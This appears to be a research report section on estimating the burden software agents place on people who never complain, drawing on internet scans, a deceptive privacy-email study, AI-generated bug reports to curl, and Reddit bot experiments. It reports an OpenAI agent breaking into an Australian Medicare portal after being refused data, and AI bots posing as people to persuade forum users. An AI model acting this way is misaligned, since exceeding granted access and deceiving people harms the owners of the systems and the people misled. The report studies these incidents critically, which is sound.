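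### Complaints about internet-wide scans

An internet-wide scan sends a tiny message, called a probe, to every public address and records which computers answer. By 2013, a group at the University of Michigan had built a scanner that could do this in under 45 minutes, and had run about 200 scans within a year. They couldn't ask the owners of billions of addresses for permission, and network operators had no standard way to signal that they didn't want to be scanned. The group expected some operators to mistake the probes for an attack, waste time responding, or be annoyed.

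The group took several precautions. The scanner contacted addresses in random order, so even at full speed a block of 256 addresses received only one probe about every 10.6 seconds. The scanning machines had names that identified them as part of a research project, and each hosted a web page that explained the scans and gave a contact address for opting out.

Over the year, 145 recipients wrote to the university. More than half of these responses came from small and medium-sized businesses (41) and home users (38). Most messages were civil. Some asked the researchers to leave a network out of future scans, while others warned that the researchers' own machines might be infected. Fifteen were hostile and threatened legal action or an attack on the university's network, and in two cases somebody did flood the network with traffic.

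Some of these 145 responses may not be complaints. Someone who writes to warn a university about an infected machine has spent time on the scan but may not resent it. The count also omits anyone who investigated the probes for an hour and didn't write, and the researchers had no record of how long anyone spent on the scan.

The group also stopped scanning the networks of 91 organisations or individuals that asked to be excluded. These networks held about 3.75 million addresses, or 0.11% of the public total, and two internet providers accounted for about 49% of them. A provider's request removes all its customers from the scans, including those who never noticed them, so the number of requests is a better guide to how many parties objected than the number of addresses. Excluded networks are also left out of later scans, so if complaints fall, it may be because the people most likely to complain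 are no longer being scanned.

The number of complaints depends on how easily people can make them. Most messages went to the university's address for reporting abuse or to the one on the scanners' web page, but some reached the help desk, the chief security officer or a departmental administrator. A count based on one mailbox would have missed these. Scanning by an unidentified owner could alarm more people and still lead to fewer complaints, because nobody would know where to write.

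People must also notice the probes. Later research found that operators who block scans often discovered them by chance while doing other maintenance. The researchers thought this might mean that most operators don't regard scans as a serious threat. It also means that whether an operator objected depended partly on whether someone happened to notice the scan.

### Emails that looked like legal threats

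In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University studied how websites handle people's requests for their personal data under European and Californian privacy law. According to Princeton University's website for the project, *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* (2021), a program took sites from a list of popular websites and from public lists of tracking sites, looked for an email address suited to privacy requests, and gave each match a confidence value. The program sent nothing if the value was low, a message describing the study if it was higher, and one or several messages from invented people if it was among the highest.

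The sender of one such message claimed to live in Nice, asked how the site handled requests for personal data, cited the California Civil Code, and expected an answer within 45 days. The researchers had checked that the program usually found the right address, but a legal-sounding email sent to the right address can still frighten the person who receives it.

MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* quotes Jeff Kosseff, who teaches cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy. A friend of his who runs a nonprofit was "terrified" by the email, although the Californian law doesn't apply to nonprofits. Kosseff, who had practised privacy law for more than a decade, said he would need to do some research before answering. In *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research*, the owner of a hobby website ranked about 350,000th in popularity describes fearing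 that the sender was gathering material for a lawsuit.

Recipients' legal expenses are less well documented than their worry. Mishcon de Reya's *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* (2021), a law firm's note on the affair, mentions "anecdotal evidence" that several recipients had consulted outside lawyers, and says that many were small or poorly funded organisations. The hobby site's owner had heard similar stories about companies. Neither source gives an amount. MediaPost reported that the number of recipients wasn't yet clear, and the project's website doesn't state it either. Some recipients probably paid for advice they didn't need, but nobody can calculate what share did so or how much they spent in total.

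Counting distressed recipients from blogs and news reports would not solve this, because the same person could easily be counted twice. MediaPost also quotes the operator of a blog called Free Radical, who had come close to a panic attack. He may be the owner of the hobby site, since both learned on a Friday that the email was part of a study.

The timing of a questionnaire would have mattered too. These people were afraid of being sued until they learned about the study, and then they were angry about the deception. Both reactions count as discomfort, but a single question asked in January would probably have recorded mainly the anger.

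The researchers had not planned to measure either reaction. Princeton's ethics board had decided that the project was not human subjects research, because it concerned websites' policies and practices and didn't ask for personally identifiable information. *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* objects that the project's explanations consistently refer to contacting "websites". If the unit of study is a website, even a reply from someone who had been awake all night counts as data about the website's policy.

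Some recipients got an email that described the study and others got one from an invented person, so the researchers could have compared how often each group complained. This would have given some idea of how much of the distress came from the disguise and how much from the questions. It would not have been a clean experiment, since the program sent the disguised messages to sites whose addresses it had identified with higher confidence, and those sites may have differed in size from the others.

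The disguise also prevented people from complaining to the sender. *"Questions About GDPR Data Access Process" Spam from Virginia* (2021), a web page from April, presented one of the emails as spam. The page could not identify the sender until an update on 15 December, almost eight months later. Until then, the researchers could not have counted an objection like this one.

The researchers stopped sending messages the same day. Jonathan Mayer, who led the project, apologised three days later, writing that he had read every message to the team and that the study had not been meant to create a burden. The team then emailed recipients once more to identify the study and advise them to disregard the earlier message. An optional question in that email about the time and money recipients had spent would have produced the missing figures without another contact, although angry recipients might have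 been more likely to answer. According to Princeton University, the team had deleted all the responses by 31 December 2021, as many recipients had asked.

Mishcon de Reya warns that if people learn to ignore deceptive privacy requests, they may start to ignore genuine ones as well. Someone whose genuine request went unanswered for that reason would be a bystander of the study, despite never receiving any of its emails.

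### Bug reports to the curl project

curl is free software for transferring data, and billions of devices contain it. A small team maintains it, led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg. People who find a possible security flaw send the team a report. Since the team decides whether each report is correct, its records come from the recipients' side, unlike most of the evaluations of agents in the previous section.

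The reports benefit curl's users. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the next release would fix 22 flaws, one serious enough for the team to bring the release forward. However, Stenberg had complained in earlier posts about made-up reports written by language models. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covered a talk in which he described a stream of low-quality reports but also said that AI tools can sometimes find flaws that other tools miss.

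The confirmed share is the proportion of reports that turn out to describe a real vulnerability. Four batches from 2026 illustrate how it varies.

| Batch | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen hours in January | 7 | 0 |
| One week in April | 7 | 1 |
| Scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, May | 5 | 1 |
| Scan by Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service, November | 45 | 5 |

The January figures are from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, and the April figures are from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. A single small batch is weak evidence of the trend. If 15% of all reports were correct, a batch of seven would contain no confirmed vulnerability about a third of the time. The project's overall share of correct reports is more informative, and Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, recounts that it had returned to about 15 or 16% by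 spring.

The November batch was the first from a service that searches open-source software for flaws. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdict on each of the batch's 45 claims. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining claim was entirely wrong, and its recommended fix would have created the weakness it warned about. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities was therefore 11%, but 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified something that needed fixing.

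Neither percentage can be compared directly with earlier ones, because the team has gradually raised its threshold for the lowest severity level. Some flaws it would once have confirmed as vulnerabilities now count as ordinary bugs, so the same reports would have had a higher confirmed share a year earlier.

According to Stenberg, made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and the challenge is now the large number of good ones. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. A correct report usually takes more work than a false one, because after checking it the team also has to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared, and publish an explanation.

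To see how this affects the measures, suppose that checking a report takes one hour and each confirmed vulnerability takes another six.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 20 | 40 |
| Confirmed share | 5% | 15% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 | 6 |
| Hours of work | 26 | 76 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities per 100 hours | 3.8 | 7.9 |

The maintainers' workload almost triples, even though the confirmed share of reports also triples and each hour of work finds about twice as many vulnerabilities. Judged by those last two measures, the senders have become more considerate. But the confirmed share measures how accurate the reports are, and accurate reports can still overwhelm a team.

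Stenberg (2026) charts several series for curl, including the hours between reports, the confirmed share and the share of worthless AI reports. These all count reports, and none measures how long the team worked on them, though the hours between reports indicate when the load is increasing.

### A month without reports

The best evidence of the burden on curl's maintainers is that they took no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. He had been working through reports nearly all day, and his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time.

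Stenberg reports that the maintainers felt relieved within a few days. They reviewed proposed features that had been waiting, improved the documentation and took time off. Only about one person ignored the announcement and emailed him a report, which he left unanswered.

The pause gave the team a period without the contact to compare with the periods before and after, which studies of remote bystanders usually lack. It resembles the runs in which Day and Karamouzas recorded people crossing a lobby without the robot. But the comparison has several weaknesses. July is a holiday month for many people, so some of the relief may have come from the summer. The maintainers had chosen the pause themselves and probably hoped it would help. They also described their relief in words rather than rating it on a scale, so its size is unknown.

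The pause may only have postponed some of the work. Stenberg expected a backlog when the form reopened in August, and by October he wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. Measuring only in July would have missed this. If each maintainer had answered one question about stress every week from June to October, the results would show how much the pause helped and how long the relief lasted.

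Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to submit less serious reports in public. Stenberg acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but hopes that more people will share it. If they do, the hours per maintainer will fall while the total stays the same, so a study of the change should report both. The new rule also helps researchers. Almost all the figures on curl have so far come from Stenberg and his team, but outsiders can now read these reports and dispute the verdicts.

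### One email with 45 findings

A count of contacts can badly underestimate the work they create, as the OSS-Scanner batch shows. The service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in a single automated email. The email was not unsolicited, because a curl maintainer had enrolled the project, and it met a limit of one message per recipient. An intrusion count for software agents would therefore record no intrusions.

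The team nevertheless spent days on the contents. Stenberg entered the findings into the public tracker gradually, to make them easier on his colleagues, and eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote about them. He found the reports far too long. He doesn't object to receiving flaws in principle, but is considering leaving the service if most of its findings remain trivial. Someone who consented before the first message may therefore no longer welcome the tenth, so a measure based on permission should recheck that permission from time to time.

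How much of this work the service added depends on what would have happened without it. Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. If so, the service saved the team from handling dozens of submissions. But he also notes that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into. Without such tools, the team might never have had to deal with many of them.

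### What senders and recipients recorded

The table compares the records of the two sides. In all three cases, the burden itself became known only through the recipients.

| Case | Sender's record | Recipients' record | Known only because recipients spoke up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet scans | Scans run, responses received, networks excluded | Their messages to the university | That some felt threatened or suspected an infection |
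| Privacy emails | Replies about privacy practices, later deleted | Messages to the researchers, blog posts, interviews | Fear of a lawsuit and the cost of lawyers |
| Reports to curl | Claimed flaws, with a severity for each in the OSS-Scanner batch | Verdicts, rate of reports, accounts of the workload | Exhaustion, and relief during the pause |

The Michigan group had the most complete sender-side record because it expected objections and prepared to receive them. It recorded every response and could compare the total with the number of scans. The privacy researchers didn't foresee that their emails would look like legal threats, so they collected replies to their questions and learned about the distress from people who were already upset.

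With curl, even a careful sender could not have discovered the problem alone, because only the recipient can add up what all the senders submit. The same was true of the code contributions that Raskin and colleagues collected. The recipients' verdicts also differ from the senders' own counts. The report on the Mythos scan listed five findings as confirmed vulnerabilities, but the team agreed with only one. The OSS-Scanner email gave a count of 45, while the team counted five, so a measure of that service's value based on its own log would have been nine times too high.

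Complaint rates from these cases can't be used to rank the senders. The Michigan scans drew 145 responses, fewer than one per scan, but most probes reached machines that nobody was watching. The privacy study has no published complaint count and no recipient count to divide it by. curl's maintainers could complain to each sender, but the next report would still come from someone else. The people who complained were also self-selected, like those who signed the Chicago petition against delivery robots, and few complaints don't necessarily mean there was little harm.

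Speaking up works better for some people than for others. Stenberg has a widely read blog and leads a project that much of the internet depends on, so his account of an exhausting spring reached other maintainers, some of whom also took a break. The owner of the hobby site posted his story to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where only a few people saw it. The affair got wide attention only after someone else posted another story about the same emails.

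## Can effects be estimated for people who are unaware or never asked?

The website owners and maintainers who complained knew that something had reached them, but many people affected by a software agent don't. The patient who finds no free slot on Thursday, for instance, will never appear in a count of complaints. To include her, researchers have to estimate effects that nobody has reported.

### Why silence misleads

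The number of complaints to expect is a product of four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *b* × *k* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of people affected, *b* the share of them who are bothered, *k* the share of bothered people who know whom to blame, and *r* the share of those who then report it.

A hypothetical agent affects 10,000 people and bothers 5% of them, or 500. If 40% of those 500 know whom to blame, and 5% of those who know complain, the operator can expect 10 complaints. If the agent hides its origin so well that only 2% know whom to blame, the expected number falls to 0.5, and the operator will most likely receive no complaints even though the agent still bothers 500 people.

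Ranking agents by complaints can therefore penalise those that disclose who operates them. Suppose one agent bothers 1% of 10,000 people but names its operator in every message, so 90% of those it bothers know whom to blame. Another bothers 10% of 10,000 people but hides its operator, so only 2% of those it bothers know. If 5% of the people who know complain, the open agent draws 4.5 complaints on average and the hidden one draws 1, although the hidden one bothers ten times as many people.

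An operator could try to estimate how many people were bothered by dividing the number of complaints by *k* × *r*. With the shares in the first example, 10 complaints imply 500 people. If only 1% of those who know whom to blame complain, the same 10 complaints imply 2,500. The operator can't learn either share from the complaints, so without a survey it knows only that at least 10 people were bothered.

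### Twelve weeks without a complaint

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach appears under 19 June, although it was 18 June in the United States.

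| Date | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | OpenAI, as nobody has read the email |
| 11 September | The agency that runs Medicare finds the email | The agency's security staff |
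| 24 September | The government announces the breach | The public |

Anyone counting complaints in the twelve weeks before the email would have found none, because *k* was zero outside OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the breach either. Only the sender had a useful record, unlike in the curl case, where only the recipients could add up what all the senders had submitted. OpenAI found the incident in its record only through a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

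The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data. The disruption was clearest for the agency's security staff, who had to investigate the report, some of them overnight. Their work began in September, almost three months after the agent's visit.

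People may not complain even when everyone knows whom to blame. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, says the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A count of investigations would therefore also be zero, this time because *r* was zero.

According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, the government said in November that it would require AI companies to report such behaviour immediately. This should raise *k*. If complaints then increase, that won't by itself show that agents have become less considerate.

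### What a low response rate can still show

With a questionnaire, people don't have to come forward on their own, but some may not reply. Suppose a researcher writes to 1,000 people whom an agent contacted. Of the 200 who answer, 20 say it bothered them. That is 10% of respondents, but the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the other 800 were bothered, to 82%, if all of them were.

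The gap between these bounds always equals the share of people who did not answer. If researchers wrote to 10,000 people and 2,000 answered, the gap would still be 80 percentage points. More information or an extra assumption can narrow the gap, as the table shows for the same 1,000 people.

| What the researcher adds | Possible share bothered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% to 82% |
| Reminders, after which 300 more answer and 30 of them were bothered | 5% to 55% |
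| Logs showing that 500 of the silent people never opened the message | 2% to 32% |
| Calls to 80 randomly chosen silent people, of whom 60 answer and 12 were bothered | 14% to 34% |
| An assumption that silent people are between a third and three times as likely to be bothered as respondents | 5% to 26% |

The calls produce a fifth as many new answers as the reminders but narrow the range more, because the 80 people called represent all 800 who were silent. Chance variation in who is called adds several percentage points at each end of the range. Using the logs requires assuming that unopened messages bothered nobody, which would be wrong if notifications woke people up. Adding the assumption in the last row takes no extra work, but a reader who doesn't share it has no reason to accept the range.

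All these calculations need a list of the people affected, which nobody has for the patients who later looked for a Thursday slot.

### Substitutes for an answer

When people don't know about an agent or can't be asked about it, researchers have to estimate its effects on them without their reports. Each method in the table relies on an assumption that is hard to check.

| Method | Main assumption | Main failure |
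|---|---|---|
| Telling a random sample afterwards and asking them | People can separate what happened from finding out about it | The news itself upsets people |
| Panels who judge logs | Readers react as the affected person would have | They see things that person did not, and miss whatever the log omits |
| Language models as simulated respondents | A model can predict how particular people would answer | It misses the minority who react unusually |
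| Comparison with periods without the agent | Nothing else changed | Ordinary variation hides small effects |
| Formal estimates of lost options | The researcher knows what other people may want to do | Deception that removes no option scores zero |

### Telling people afterwards

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers illustrates how much disclosure can change people's reactions. Over several months, their bots posted more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions. The forum has over 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The bots posed as people, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

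The forum's moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025, in a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. If any users had complained earlier, the company had not learned of the experiment from their complaints.

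*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, reports that the community's main objections were that the researchers had not asked for consent, had broken a rule against undisclosed automation, had used false identities, and had personalised comments without permission. None of this is obvious from a single comment. Someone who found a comment thoughtful when it appeared could therefore be angry about it in April, and a questionnaire at either time would have recorded only one of these reactions.

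A two-step survey could record both people's experience of the discussion and their reaction to learning about the bots. Researchers would first ask a random sample of people who had received a bot's reply what they had thought of the discussion, without mentioning bots. They would then explain the experiment and ask how people felt about it. They could also explain it to members who had received no such reply and ask them the same question. If the two groups were equally upset, the recipients' second answer would mainly reflect opinions about the experiment rather than the effect of receiving a comment.

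Even the second group may be affected. *How Far Did They Go?* argues that such experiments may harm a community's shared norms as well as individuals, and a member who never saw a bot's comment may now trust the forum less. It is therefore unclear which group to use when calculating the share of people who objected. If 100 people objected, they would be about 6% of the 1,700 people the bots answered, assuming each comment answered a different person, but less than 0.003% of the forum's members.

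Telling people about an experiment afterwards is fairly cheap when researchers can reach them. After an experiment with a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) invited the participants to a follow-up task that explained the findings. 1,469 people completed it, typically in less than two minutes, for a bonus of $0.50 each, and 839 of them left comments. But these were paid crowdworkers who had agreed to take part in research. Without such an agreement, many people on a forum would probably ignore the invitation or mistake it for spam.

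Researchers also need to ask about the specific reaction they want to measure. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants learned afterwards that the AI had been biased and could ask the researchers to remove their data, but none did. This is more informative than receiving no unprompted complaints, because the participants knew who was responsible and had been offered a way to object. Still, someone can resent a deception and see no reason to withdraw their data.

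*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reveals an AI assistant's hidden incentive to participants, then asks them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that it is morally wrong. This rating is a moral judgement, and a person might give a 7 to something that never bothered her. Measuring comfort would require a separate question about how she felt.

People may also have forgotten the encounter. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), human and bot accounts gave awards to Reddit users without asking for their consent. The researchers thought it unworkable to tell recipients about the experiment by private message, because users see so much content that they are unlikely to remember the interaction. They plan to post about the experiment on Reddit instead, but only some recipients will see the post, and those who respond will be self-selected.

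The researchers could check their assumption about memory by messaging 200 randomly chosen recipients with a link to the award. If hardly anyone remembered it, it probably caused little discomfort at the time, but recipients might still mind having been part of an experiment. The Zurich researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rules and defended the experiment by citing the topic's importance to society. According to a post by the programmer Simon Willison, the moderators replied that experimenting on people without their consent was unnecessary. Volunteers would be easier to ask, but they would know they were in a study.

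### Panels and simulated respondents

A panel can judge an agent's log without anyone contacting the people affected. Like spectators who rate a robot from a video, the panelists weren't there, and they may also know too much. The log contains the user's instructions and everything else the agent did, while a receptionist who dealt with the agent, for example, saw only a few messages. It would be better to show the panel only those messages first, record its ratings, and then reveal the rest.

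Panels should also rate an agent's conduct separately from its consequences. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy said its impact was "relatively minor". The two statements are compatible because one is about the conduct and the other about the effect. Panel members asked for a single score would have to combine the two, and they would probably do so in different ways.

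A panel's ratings also depend on who kept the log. OpenAI supplied the first account of what its agent had read, and the Australian government then started its own forensic investigation. Researchers could test how well a panel predicts real reactions by giving it cases where the affected people have already said how they felt. If the panel consistently underestimates their discomfort, its ratings for unaware people are probably too low as well.

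An even cheaper method is to describe a person and an event to a language model and ask it to answer as that person would. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this using two-hour interviews with each participant. The simulated people reproduced the participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

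Later results were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues, compared people's answers with those of their simulated versions in 19 studies. The simulated answers were about 75% accurate, but their correlation with the real ones was only about 0.2, so they were little help in predicting who would answer higher or lower than others.

If an agent bothers 5% of bystanders, a model that always predicts "not bothered" is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the people who minded. Researchers can correct the model's overall estimate by comparing it with real answers from a random sample, but simulated answers that correlate with real ones at 0.2 add very little information. Even with the best weighting, 400 human answers plus any number of these simulated ones would be about as informative as 417 human answers alone.

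Neither test included people whom an agent had affected without their knowledge. Testing a model on such people would require their real answers, so someone would have to tell at least some of them what had happened. Until someone does this, simulated respondents are more useful for trying out a questionnaire's wording than for estimating how many people mind.

### Estimates that need no answers

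An agent's effect on people who are unaware of it can be estimated by comparing periods with and without the agent. A dental surgery could refuse bookings by agents in randomly chosen weeks, then compare how many patients leave the booking page without an appointment in those weeks and in the others. Choosing the weeks at random makes it less likely that a holiday or a flu outbreak explains the difference.

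Small effects are hard to detect this way. If 20% of patients normally leave without an appointment and agents raise this to 21%, the surgery would need about 25,600 visits under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The periods can also affect each other, since an agent that books three weeks ahead takes slots from patients who look during a week without agents. The count of people who left without an appointment also doesn't show how many minded. In the Medicare case there was apparently no disruption to count, because the portal kept working and nobody noticed the agent.

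Formal estimates start from what other people can still do. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose that an agent should take into account how its actions affect others' future wellbeing and options. The agent doesn't know what the others want, so it uses a list of possible goals with a probability for each. In simplified form, the prospects of another person are

*W*(*s*) = *p*₁*V*₁(*s*) + *p*₂*V*₂(*s*) + … + *p*ₘ*V*ₘ(*s*)

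where *s* is the state in which the agent leaves the world, *p*ⱼ is the probability that the person has goal *j*, and *V*ⱼ(*s*) is how well she could then pursue it. The researchers add a term of this kind to the agent's own reward. As a measure, one could calculate *W* with and without the agent's action and take the difference.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next patient can come only on Thursday and a 70% chance that any day will do. If the Thursday slot is free, she gets everything she wants in either case, so *W* is 1. If an agent has taken it, she gets 0 if she can come only on Thursday, and 0.9 if any day will do, because she still has to wait. *W* is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, a loss of 0.37. If the chance that she can come only on Thursday is 5%, the loss is only about 0.15. Nobody has asked her what she wants, so the estimate depends on a guess, and these two guesses give losses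 that differ by more than a factor of two.

Like Yang and colleagues, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues worked with small simulated worlds, where a researcher can specify everyone's goals. Outside such worlds, the list of goals will be incomplete, and an omission can change the result completely. A forum member who argued with a Zurich bot could do everything afterwards that she could do before, so her estimated loss is zero unless the list includes a wish to know whether she is talking to a person.

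### Is it discomfort if nobody feels it?

Under the usual definition, a person who never notices an agent is comfortable because it neither annoys nor stresses her, even though she may have lost something. This definition ties the measure to something a person can report and keeps comfort separate from privacy, honesty and fair access, which have their own measures. If a comfort score fell every time an agent read a file without permission, it would change even when nobody's feelings did, so it would not be a valid measure of comfort.

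The opposite answer is that a comfort measure should estimate whether people would mind if they knew, because their present calm depends on a false belief. If only felt discomfort counts, an agent can improve its score by hiding, and a perfectly concealed deception scores as causing no discomfort. The Zurich case also suggests that unawareness may only postpone discomfort, since people objected as soon as they learned what had happened.

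This second answer also has a problem, because a disclosure can upset people who have lost nothing. Some Australians may have read about an agent in a Medicare portal and worried about their medical histories, which the portal did not contain. Their worry was real, but counting all of it against the agent would exaggerate what the agent did, and ignoring it would again reward secrecy.

It seems best to use "comfort" only for what people feel, and to report two other results beside it. These are the share of a random sample who mind once they have heard an accurate account, and a record of breaches and losses that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. In the Medicare case, the public's discomfort would then be zero before 24 September, but the unauthorised access would still be on record from June.
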